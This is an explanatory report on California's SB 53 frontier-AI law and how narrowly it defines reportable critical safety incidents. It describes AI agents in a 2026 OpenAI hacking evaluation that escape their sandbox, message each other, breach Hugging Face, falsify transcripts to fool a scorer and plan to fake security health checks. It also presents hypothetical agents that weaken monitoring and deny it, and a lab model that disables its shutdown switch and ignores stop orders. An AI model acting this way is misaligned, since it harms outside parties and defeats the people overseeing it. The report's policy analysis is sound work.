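# California's SB 53 incident reports and whether outside researchers can use them

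## What SB 53 requires and who receives it

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law about the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest companies that build these models must publish how they manage the most serious risks. All companies that build them must report certain serious events, known as critical safety incidents, to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The law requires disclosure but sets no safety standard that models must meet before release. Some of what companies disclose is public, but the incident reports go to the state in confidence.

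### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his much tougher bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a large model, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors, all under a new state board. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing, reproduces much of the veto message. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

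Newsom then asked three scholars to work out what such rules might look like: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published its report on 17 June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorsed no particular bill but set out an approach called "trust but verify". Developers know more about their own models than anyone else does, so a state that wants to understand the risks has to start with what they disclose. But disclosures can be wrong or self-serving, so someone independent has to be able to test them. One of the report's case studies was the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. The report also recommended an adverse event reporting system, like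 those for aviation and vaccines, in which companies would have to report harms that appear after release and users could do so voluntarily.

Wiener expanded SB 53 around these ideas. In a press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he announced that companies would report critical safety incidents to the state Attorney General. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), summarized the draft, under which that one office would receive and review the reports, sue over violations and update the definition of which developers the law covered.

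The final law sends the reports to Cal OES instead. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a plain-language summary from the time of signing, says this "suddenly makes Cal OES an important governing body for frontier AI". The Attorney General kept the power to sue, however, so Cal OES cannot itself seek a penalty from a company that fails to file.

Other late amendments, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in September, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential. They also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. The audits were the bill's clearest provision for verification, and without them more of the checking falls to those who can read the confidential reports.

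Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes welcomed it as a law that "moves us towards" the principles in their report (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Newsom described its purpose in terms of the state's own ability to "monitor, evaluate, and respond to critical safety incidents" (*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, 2025).

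New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California has also added to SB 53. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes one law that creates a class of state-approved private auditors, called independent verification organizations, and another that sets up a registry of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

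### Which companies and which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places duties on two tiers of company, frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

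Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties clause, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue would therefore have to report an incident but would face no fine under that clause for failing to report it.

SB 53 applies to roughly five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, which names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

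SB 53's thresholds combine company size and computing power. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against thresholds based on company size because small firms can build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They also advised against relying on computing power alone, since it predicts risk poorly and any threshold based on it may need very frequent updates as training methods improve. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update SB 53's thresholds. Cal OES receives a report of an incident at a developer below the computing threshold only if someone submits one voluntarily.

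The other key term is catastrophic risk. Under the definition that the California Legislature adopted, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must reach a certain size: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damaged or lost, in a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes. The model must also be doing one of these things:

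- giving expert-level help in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk also does not count if it comes from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage to property.

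The words "single incident" limit which harms can be added together. The July draft had a higher casualty threshold, more than 100 people, but it also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose a model carried out six separate cyberattacks in one campaign and each did $200 million of damage. Under the July wording, the state could have added them up to $1.2 billion. Under the final wording, each attack arguably counts separately and falls well below the $1 billion threshold.

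SB 53 uses its definition of catastrophic risk to define a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event, most of them involving death, injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the hack involving OpenAI that had become public by September 2026.

### What the law produces

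SB 53 generates five kinds of document, and they differ a good deal in who gets to read them.

| Document | Who files it | Who receives it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (the law's "frontier AI framework"): how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Anyone, on the company's website | Yes, with redactions |
| Transparency report: basic facts about a new model; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | All frontier developers, on or before release | Anyone, on the company's website | Yes, with redactions |
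| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers; members of the public may also file | Cal OES | No; an anonymized annual report is due from 2027 |
| Internal-use summary: any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's use of its own models | Large frontier developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES | No |
| Employee report: a warning of serious danger or of a breach of the law | Staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company | No; the Attorney General owes an anonymized annual report from 2027 |

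Anyone can read a company's framework, which describes how it plans to find and limit catastrophic risks, and its transparency reports, which cover what it assessed before releasing a model. The company may include a transparency report in the longer "system card" it issues with a new model. Neither document has to record what goes wrong after release. That information goes into the incident reports, which are exempt from the Public Records Act, the California law that lets anyone request records held by state and local agencies. The internal-use summaries and employee reports are also exempt.

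Even less is public about models that a company uses only internally. A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes a model available to others, and sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. Until then, the internal-use summary, which goes to Cal OES, may be the only regular document the law requires about that particular model.

A company that redacts a published framework must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing. The law has no comparable requirement for individual incident reports, so outsiders may never learn that a report exists unless the company or the state chooses to mention it.

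### What outside researchers would do with the reports

In this report, an outside researcher is someone who studies AI risk without working for a developer or for an agency entitled to the reports. Examples include university scientists, staff at independent evaluation groups, and people who write international assessments such as the *International AI Safety Report*, which nearly 100 experts from 30 countries produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in January 2025. That assessment describes an "evidence dilemma," in which rules made before there is good evidence may prove useless, while rules that wait for it may come too late. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out laws like SB 53, presents the law as a way to ease that dilemma by generating more evidence about AI risks.

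One use for that evidence is estimating rates, such as how often models escape their developers' control. This requires a count of the cases, a definition that every company applies in the same way, and some measure of exposure, such as how many models were running and for how long. At present the count depends largely on what companies choose to announce, so a company that looks hard for such events and announces them will seem worse than one that does neither. Mandatory reports could correct some of that bias, but they would not provide the measure of exposure.

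Researchers also want to check companies' claims. A framework has to explain how the developer manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. If a model does so, a report of the event is the natural way to test whether the safeguards worked as described. Moses asserts that companies' risk reports consistently understate threats and omit important information, including cases of models going rogue. Outsiders cannot easily confirm or refute that charge without records of the events.

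Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that a technique for breaking one model's safeguards often works on others, and that pooled reports can expose flaws common to many systems.

These uses require different levels of detail. An anonymized total could help researchers estimate an incident rate, but it would not let anyone test a named company's claims. Finding a shared flaw requires a technical account of what happened.

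People who want the incident reports opened and people who want them kept closed can both cite the working group's own report. In it, Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should often favor public disclosure, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to notice harm from a technology. They were more cautious in their chapter on adverse events, where they accepted that reports to government could stay confidential to protect proprietary information and suggested that agencies might share anonymized findings with other companies.

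The findings at the start of the act show the same tension. The California Legislature declared that mandatory reporting by frontier developers is necessary "to provide the government and the public with timely and accurate information". That sentence follows a complaint about companies' uneven voluntary reporting, and it reads most naturally as a case for the published documents. The next finding is about critical safety incidents, and its stated aim is to inform public authorities so that the government can respond, with no mention of the public as a recipient. In a last finding, at the end of the act, the Legislature defends the secrecy of the reports on the ground that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

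Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which leads to the confidential filing portal, repeats word for word the sentence about the government and the public.

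## Deciding whether an incident must be reported

Before a company reports a critical safety incident to Cal OES, it must first decide, without input from Cal OES, whether the event qualifies as one. If the company concludes that the event falls outside the definition, SB 53 does not require it to file a report, and the state may learn of the event only from the news. The definition, in section 22757.11(d) of California's Business and Professions Code, is short and hard to satisfy.

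### Four questions for the developer

An event has to fit only one of four categories. They cover any frontier model, including one that the company has never released. Following the order in which the California Legislature listed them, a developer has to ask:

1. Did someone access, alter or copy the model's weights without authorization, and did that result in death or bodily injury?
2. Did a catastrophic risk become real and cause harm?
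3. Did the developer lose control of the model, and did that cause death or bodily injury?
4. Did the model use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring? If so, did this happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk?

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Yet even if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would have to tell Cal OES only if the theft led to a death or injury. The company might never learn of such harm, because the thief would have no reason to reveal which model it had used in an attack.

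Weight theft, catastrophic harm and loss of control must be reported only if they cause actual harm, and the amount required differs. One injured person is enough for theft or loss of control. Catastrophic harm must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it is the only one of the three that counts property damage. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone, the incident would not meet any of the three definitions.

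Arnold and Llerena (2026), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a law covering only incidents that cause massive damage or loss of life gives the government and the public little information they would not already have. The Legislature's findings partly support this objection. They describe incident reporting as a way to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a risk is no longer just emerging once it has killed someone.

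A press release from the California State Senate suggests a broader reporting duty than the law imposes. Its examples of reportable incidents include "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", with no mention of death or injury.

### How the categories narrowed in 2025

The examples in the press release fit the July 2025 draft better than the final act. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that draft would have required a developer to report any theft of model weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. The final act's chapter on whistleblowers has a second definition of a critical safety incident, which is wider on this one point.

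| Kind of event | July 2025 draft | Final law, for reports to Cal OES | Final law, whistleblower chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to weights, or changing or copying them | Always counts | Counts if it results in death or bodily injury | Counts if it results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Counts | Counts, under a mostly narrower definition of catastrophic risk | Same as for reports to Cal OES |
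| Loss of control | Counts if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Counts if it causes death or bodily injury | Same as for reports to Cal OES |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Counts outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as for reports to Cal OES |

Lawmakers made these cuts before the bill's last committee hearing in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that hearing listed them among several changes meant to answer the bill's opponents, and described them as limiting certain categories to events that actually result in harm. The committee did not separately list the words about catastrophic risk at the end of the deception category, which have since mattered more than any others in the definition.

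The category for catastrophic harm also shrank, because of a change elsewhere. Under the July draft, a model only had to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" that did catastrophic-scale damage. The final law requires the model to have carried out the attack with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a frontier model as an assistant in an attack that caused $2 billion of damage, the July wording would have covered it, but the final wording probably does not.

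The wider definition in the whistleblower chapter helps to determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not require companies to report anything. The chapter covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so the wider definition makes it easier for an engineer who guards weights against commercial theft to claim protection. It also means that a theft can count as a critical safety incident in that chapter but not in the one on reporting. If a rival copied a company's weights and caused the company heavy financial losses, but nobody was hurt, the company would not have to tell Cal OES. The act would protect an engineer on its security team who reported the matter to the Attorney General, but only if the engineer had reasonable cause to believe that it revealed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB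 53.

### The deception test

Deception of the developer is the only category that can apply before anyone gets hurt. An event must meet all four of the category's conditions to qualify.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. Lying to a customer or another company does not count. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", and it is unclear whether a model has to intend to mislead or producing a false record is enough.

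The deception must also have served to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that openly breaks through a barrier does not meet both conditions, and neither does one that lies about something unrelated. The law does not clearly require the subversion to succeed.

SB 53 does not require developers to report deception by a model within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This is because developers deliberately create situations that could lead a model to deceive them, so that they see it happen in tests rather than in real use. The exception does not extend to evaluations designed for other purposes.

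Finally, the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act gives no baseline for this increase. The comparison could be with the company's earlier models, with its last risk assessment, or with what it believed the day before.

The Legislature directed that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which favors reporting in a close case. But a court might hesitate to read a definition broadly when lawmakers had recently and deliberately narrowed it.

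### The Hugging Face breach

The first well-known case for the deception test arose in July 2026, within seven months of the law taking effect, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement on the breach that it had switched off the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, to see their full ability. The models ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each running copy, or agent, to work alone.

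The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. Many of the tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck rarely gave up.

Instead, they looked for ways to cheat. Agents found flaws in an internal software service and used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. OpenAI later let three outside researchers study the agents' behavior over a limited period. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about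 1,200 agents were on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI first described the attack as a search for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate correct answers. Most of them were searching Hugging Face for clues about how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check their logs and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

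The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials before the company locked them out on 13 July. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. A security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and both companies had publicly disclosed the incident by the next day. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

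### Applying the test to the breach

Arnold and Llerena quickly ruled out the three categories that depend on harm, because nobody suffered a physical injury and the known financial damage was limited. That left the deception category, and they found every part of its test uncertain to some degree. They were writing within days of OpenAI's first statement, when much less was known.

They saw two plausible answers to whether the agents had used deceptive techniques. The agents had tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information after getting around its restrictions, which looks like deception, but they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. Public accounts at that point did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

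Evidence of subverted controls is easier to find. OpenAI itself wrote that its models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet". The law covers subverting either controls or monitoring, and the sandbox was a control, so this part of the definition is met even though OpenAI was not running the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning on these evaluations. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had used deception to get out of the sandbox or had only exploited software flaws.

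The exception for evaluations caused the most confusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception depends on what the evaluation was designed to elicit. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably fell outside the exception, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not a real attack on another company.

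Their reading fits the wording better, and later evidence supports it. OpenAI described the evaluation as an attempt to measure cyber capabilities, not to find out whether models would deceive it. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' instructions, which limited the agents to the one specified weakness and included a warning that any other approach would fail. An agent that attacked Hugging Face was therefore doing something the test prohibited. KQED itself made much the same distinction when it summarized OpenAI as having told the models to hack but not to break into another company's servers.

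Arnold and Llerena thought the catastrophic-risk condition was the hardest to satisfy. The ability to hack without human help makes a model more dangerous, but so do most capability improvements, and the breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, but called the answer unclear.

They also saw the test as circular. A company often cannot tell whether an event involved deception or revealed a greater danger until somebody investigates it, but one purpose of incident reporting is to prompt such investigations. The New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident the same way as California's, so they share this problem.

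### What the falsified logs change

Wijk and colleagues' report, published on 26 August, supplied some of the facts that Arnold and Llerena had lacked. The team reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which log each agent's reasoning and actions. They found clear evidence in at least 96 of them (roughly 7%) that the agent had falsified part of the record, for example by replacing a real output with a fake one. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

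The falsifications the team found were small, obvious tests, and in every case the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. The team found no case of an agent successfully altering earlier entries in its transcript or using false entries on a large scale for some further goal, but it could not rule out subtler tampering. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and warned that the model might have missed deception or described it too charitably.

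Planting false entries in a log is hard to see as anything but a deceptive technique. The argument that the agents merely used every means available is much weaker after August, at least for those 96 or so. OpenAI could still argue that they were trying to trick grading software, not their developer. But OpenAI ran the evaluation and kept the transcripts, and a company watches its models largely through software. If deceiving an automated check never counted as deceiving the developer, the category would apply only when a model misled a human directly, and the statute contains no such limit.

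The link between the deception and the controls is more doubtful. A scorer measures how well a model performs and does not restrain it. The agents were preparing to deceive a scorer that would read their logs for signs of cheating, which is close to monitoring, but OpenAI was not using such a scorer. Whether their preparations count depends on whether "to subvert" describes what the model was trying to do or what it achieved.

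Another finding in the same report avoids this difficulty. Agents frequently reasoned about how to evade Hugging Face's and OpenAI's automated security checks, including by faking health checks on OpenAI's infrastructure. Those checks were real, and an agent that faked one would have deceived its developer's monitoring in the ordinary sense. Wijk and colleagues describe most of this reasoning as short-sighted, with agents working around whatever blocked their next step. They found very little reasoning about hiding from people, and the clearest examples involved Hugging Face and other outside targets, which do not count under the statute.

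The remaining category is catastrophic risk, and the evidence for it is mixed. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on SB 53's list of dangerous conduct. The only missing element was the scale of the harm, and this category does not require harm. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers a company's development and use of a model, so it doesn't matter that the main model was never for sale.

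OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that loss-of-control incidents are possible with today's models. It paused some of its training and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. A company that reacts this way will find it awkward to argue that it learned of no material increase in risk.

On the other hand, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also concluded that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On that view, the breach exposed a badly guarded test, and the company could fix the problem by extending safeguards it already had. The agents were also trying to get a test score, which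 is very different from carrying out an attack that kills more than 50 people.

With the August evidence, there is a good case that at least some of the agents met the first three conditions. One could argue either way about the catastrophic-risk condition, which was not in the July 2025 draft. Under that draft, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach. It might have had to report it even if there had been no deception, because loss of control that damaged property would have been enough.

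### How Cal OES answered

Cal OES gave its answer before most of this evidence was public. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Pho reported the testimony in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, but did not say which condition Snow thought the breach had failed to meet. Snow could not have taken into account the finding that agents had succeeded in falsifying their logs, because Wijk and colleagues did not learn this until their final visit to OpenAI, on 15 and 16 August.

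A spokesperson later defended the office's position to Mission Local, writing that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, since a criminal breaking into an AI company's payroll system, for example, would have nothing to do with SB 53. But in this case the company's own models carried out the attack after getting past controls meant to contain them, and the general point does not explain why such an event should fall outside the deception category. Pho's article, published more than a week after the METR and Redwood report, records no change in the office's view.

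Cal OES does not make the final decision on whether an incident must be reported. Only the Attorney General can sue a company for failing to report, and a court would then have to interpret the definition. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach, though it is unclear whether the investigation covers reporting under SB 53.

Members of the Legislature were less satisfied. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. People outside the state government would therefore have difficulty interpreting a month in which Cal OES received no reports. It could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious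 things happened below the threshold, or that a company ignored the law.

Wiener's public position shifted over the summer. In July, he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong and described it as a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. In September, he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach because it gave the state several ways to act.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of SB 1047 gives Wiener's claim some support. The bill would have penalized developers when a model caused theft or property damage, and the summary mentions no $1 billion minimum. It would also have let the Attorney General demand unredacted records. Those powers could have brought the state into the case even without an incident report. They do not prove that OpenAI would have had to file one, and Wiener's claim is broader than that.

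Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That reply is weak for this problem because the annual review that the California Legislature assigned to the Department of Technology covers the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not critical safety incident. The Legislature also didn't give Cal OES an express power to redefine critical safety incident. Cal OES can adopt rules that let companies comply through an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard, but widening the duty under California's own definition would require a new law.

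### A hypothetical case: agents that weaken monitoring

The deception category raises different problems when a model interferes with monitoring during ordinary work. Suppose a company gives two agents routine maintenance tasks, and each weakens the company's safety monitoring because it interprets its instructions as permission to do so. One reports what it did, and the other denies it when an engineer asks.

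Two conditions that were hard to apply in the Hugging Face case are easy to apply here. The agents interfere with monitoring itself, so we don't need to ask whether a scorer counts as monitoring. They are also doing routine work, so the exception for evaluations does not apply.

Deception is harder to establish. An agent that misreads an instruction and openly turns down a monitor has made a serious mistake, but it has not deceived anyone. The agent that gives a false denial is a stronger case, but it does so after weakening the monitoring, and the test in SB 53 is whether the model used deception *to* subvert the monitoring. The denial arguably meets that test if it helped keep the monitoring weak, but the connection is much looser if the agent was only giving a wrong account of something it had finished doing. Language models also make false statements about their own actions by mistake,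 and a developer that cannot explain the behavior will struggle to tell which of these happened.

The catastrophic risk requirement is again the main obstacle to reporting. There is a reasonable argument that risk has increased, because a model that switches off its monitoring system removes a safeguard against every danger on SB 53's list, and if it also lies about doing so, the company may not know the safeguard is gone. But neither agent in this example has attacked or injured anyone, and a company that attributes the behavior to a misread instruction is unlikely to conclude that it demonstrates a material increase in the risk of mass death or a billion-dollar loss. The company is the first to make that judgment, and must do so within the 15 days SB 53 allows for a report.

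## Filing a report and what it tells the state

A company that decides it must report an incident uses an online portal, which anyone can open from a link or QR code on the Cal OES website. The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which Cal OES oversees and which the Governor of California (2026) described as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. Large developers also use the portal to submit their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use.

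The Cal OES page for filers reproduces SB 53's clause on internal-use summaries but not its definition of a critical safety incident or its deadlines for reporting one. A company has to look those up in the linked text of the act.

### Deadlines

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, but does not define discovery. It could mean learning that the event happened or learning the facts that make it reportable, which can come weeks later. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents on 20 July 2026. If the breach was reportable and the clock started then, the report was due by 4 August. But part of the case for calling it reportable rests on falsified logs, and the outside investigators learned only in mid-August that agents had succeeded in falsifying them. If OpenAI learned this at the same time and the clock started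 then, the report was due at the end of August. This second reading gives a company more time if it investigates slowly, which fits poorly with the Legislature's stated aim of informing public authorities promptly.

Three business groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. Their letter appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of the bill for the Assembly's floor vote. The act partly addresses this complaint by letting a developer file what it knows and amend the report later. But amending is optional, so if a company discovers in the sixth week that an incident was far worse than it first thought, it has no clear duty to tell Cal OES.

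A developer that finds an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority does not have to be Cal OES. A company that has told the police still seems to have to report to Cal OES within 15 days, because that duty covers "any critical safety incident". But the act makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, so a company could argue that telling the police replaces the report to Cal OES.

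The 24-hour duty also begins later than its purpose would suggest, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and most of those involve harm that has already happened. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and starts tampering with a water treatment plant. Until someone gets hurt, SB 53 does not clearly require the developer to warn anyone, unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that meets the deception test. Other laws might require an earlier warning.

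### Reports from the public

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. Cal OES must review every report from a frontier developer but may choose whether to review reports from anyone else. This discretion spares the office from having to review large numbers of complaints about chatbots, but a good tip from an outsider could go unread.

The victims of an incident may know about it before the developer does. According to Arnold and Llerena, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Hugging Face could have reported the attack to Cal OES in those five days, but it would have struggled to explain why the attack qualified as a critical safety incident, since that depended on what the agents had done inside OpenAI.

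SB 53 does not define what a review involves. Cal OES has no deadline for finishing one, and no duty to investigate an incident or decide whether the developer handled it well.

### The four required fields

The reporting mechanism must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

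To see how much this tells the state, suppose that a company uses an unreleased model to run an automated chemistry laboratory. On 3 March 2027, an engineer sees a reaction overheating and orders the model to stop. The model continues the experiment, and fumes injure a technician before staff can cut the power. The company's logs show that the model had disabled the laboratory's remote shutdown switch two days earlier, and that it had ignored two other stop orders in February. The company could file this report:

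| Required field | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 March 2027 |
| Reasons it qualifies | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing bodily injury |
| Short and plain statement | A model operating laboratory equipment did not respond to an instruction to stop. One employee inhaled fumes and received medical treatment. Staff shut down the equipment by hand. |
| Associated with internal use? | Yes |

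All of this is true and fills all four fields, but Cal OES would not learn about the shutdown switch or the earlier stop orders. It might not learn which model was involved either, because the required information does not include the model's name.

A separate rule in SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The company might have broken that rule if it had written that the model had never ignored an instruction before, but saying nothing about February is legally much safer. The rule also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

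The field for reasons may be the most useful of the four, because it shows how a company interprets the law. If several companies reported deception by their models, Cal OES could compare what each considered a material increase in catastrophic risk. But it would see only the reasoning of companies that decided to report. A company that decides an event does not qualify has no duty to explain why, and Cal OES would learn more from those decisions about whether the definition is too narrow.

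### What a minimal report leaves out

Arnold and Llerena listed questions that OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach left unanswered, including some from the researcher Stephen Casper. They argue that existing state laws, which require little more than a date and a brief summary, are unlikely to provide the answers.

Several of the questions concern how alarming the event was, such as how secure the models' environment was before they escaped and what prompts and incentives they had. In the laboratory example, the model might have disabled a well-protected switch by finding an unknown flaw in the switch's software, or the company might have given the model permission to change the switch's settings. The model might have ignored the stop order because engineers had told it to finish every experiment no matter what, or it might have done so without any such pressure. These cases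 call for quite different responses, but the company could describe all of them with the same three sentences.

Arnold and Llerena also ask whether the models involved had weaker safeguards than the public versions. This mattered a lot in the OpenAI case because OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. An official who didn't know this might overestimate the danger from OpenAI's public products or underestimate what its models can do without safeguards.

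Other questions are about the company's conduct, such as how it detected the incident, how long that took, and whether similar earlier events should have warned it. These are the facts a company has most reason to leave out. Pho reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, about two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The four fields would not have required OpenAI to mention this.

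The last group of questions covers whether any harm is continuing, when the company will start using the model again, and with what safeguards. An emergency agency would presumably want those answers first, but a company can file a complete report without them.

It makes sense to keep the first report short because the people who know most about an incident may still be trying to stop it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where fast reporting would interfere with the response, a company could send a simple notice at first and a thorough report once the incident is over or when officials ask for one. SB 53 requires something close to the simple notice but does not require the thorough report.

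### Getting more detail, and penalizing silence

SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand more information about an incident. It does not authorize the office to inspect a company's logs, interview its staff or order an outside investigation. Cal OES can still ask questions, and a company that wants a good relationship with the state may answer them.

Cal OES may have more freedom in designing the form. The act requires a mechanism that "includes" the four pieces of information, which arguably allows the office to add others, such as the name of the model or the time it took to detect the incident. It is less clear that a company would violate SB 53 by leaving the extra fields blank.

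SB 53 has no rule specifying what incident records developers must preserve, so the evidence might be gone even if the state later obtained the power to investigate. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that reporting rules specify what data developers must preserve.

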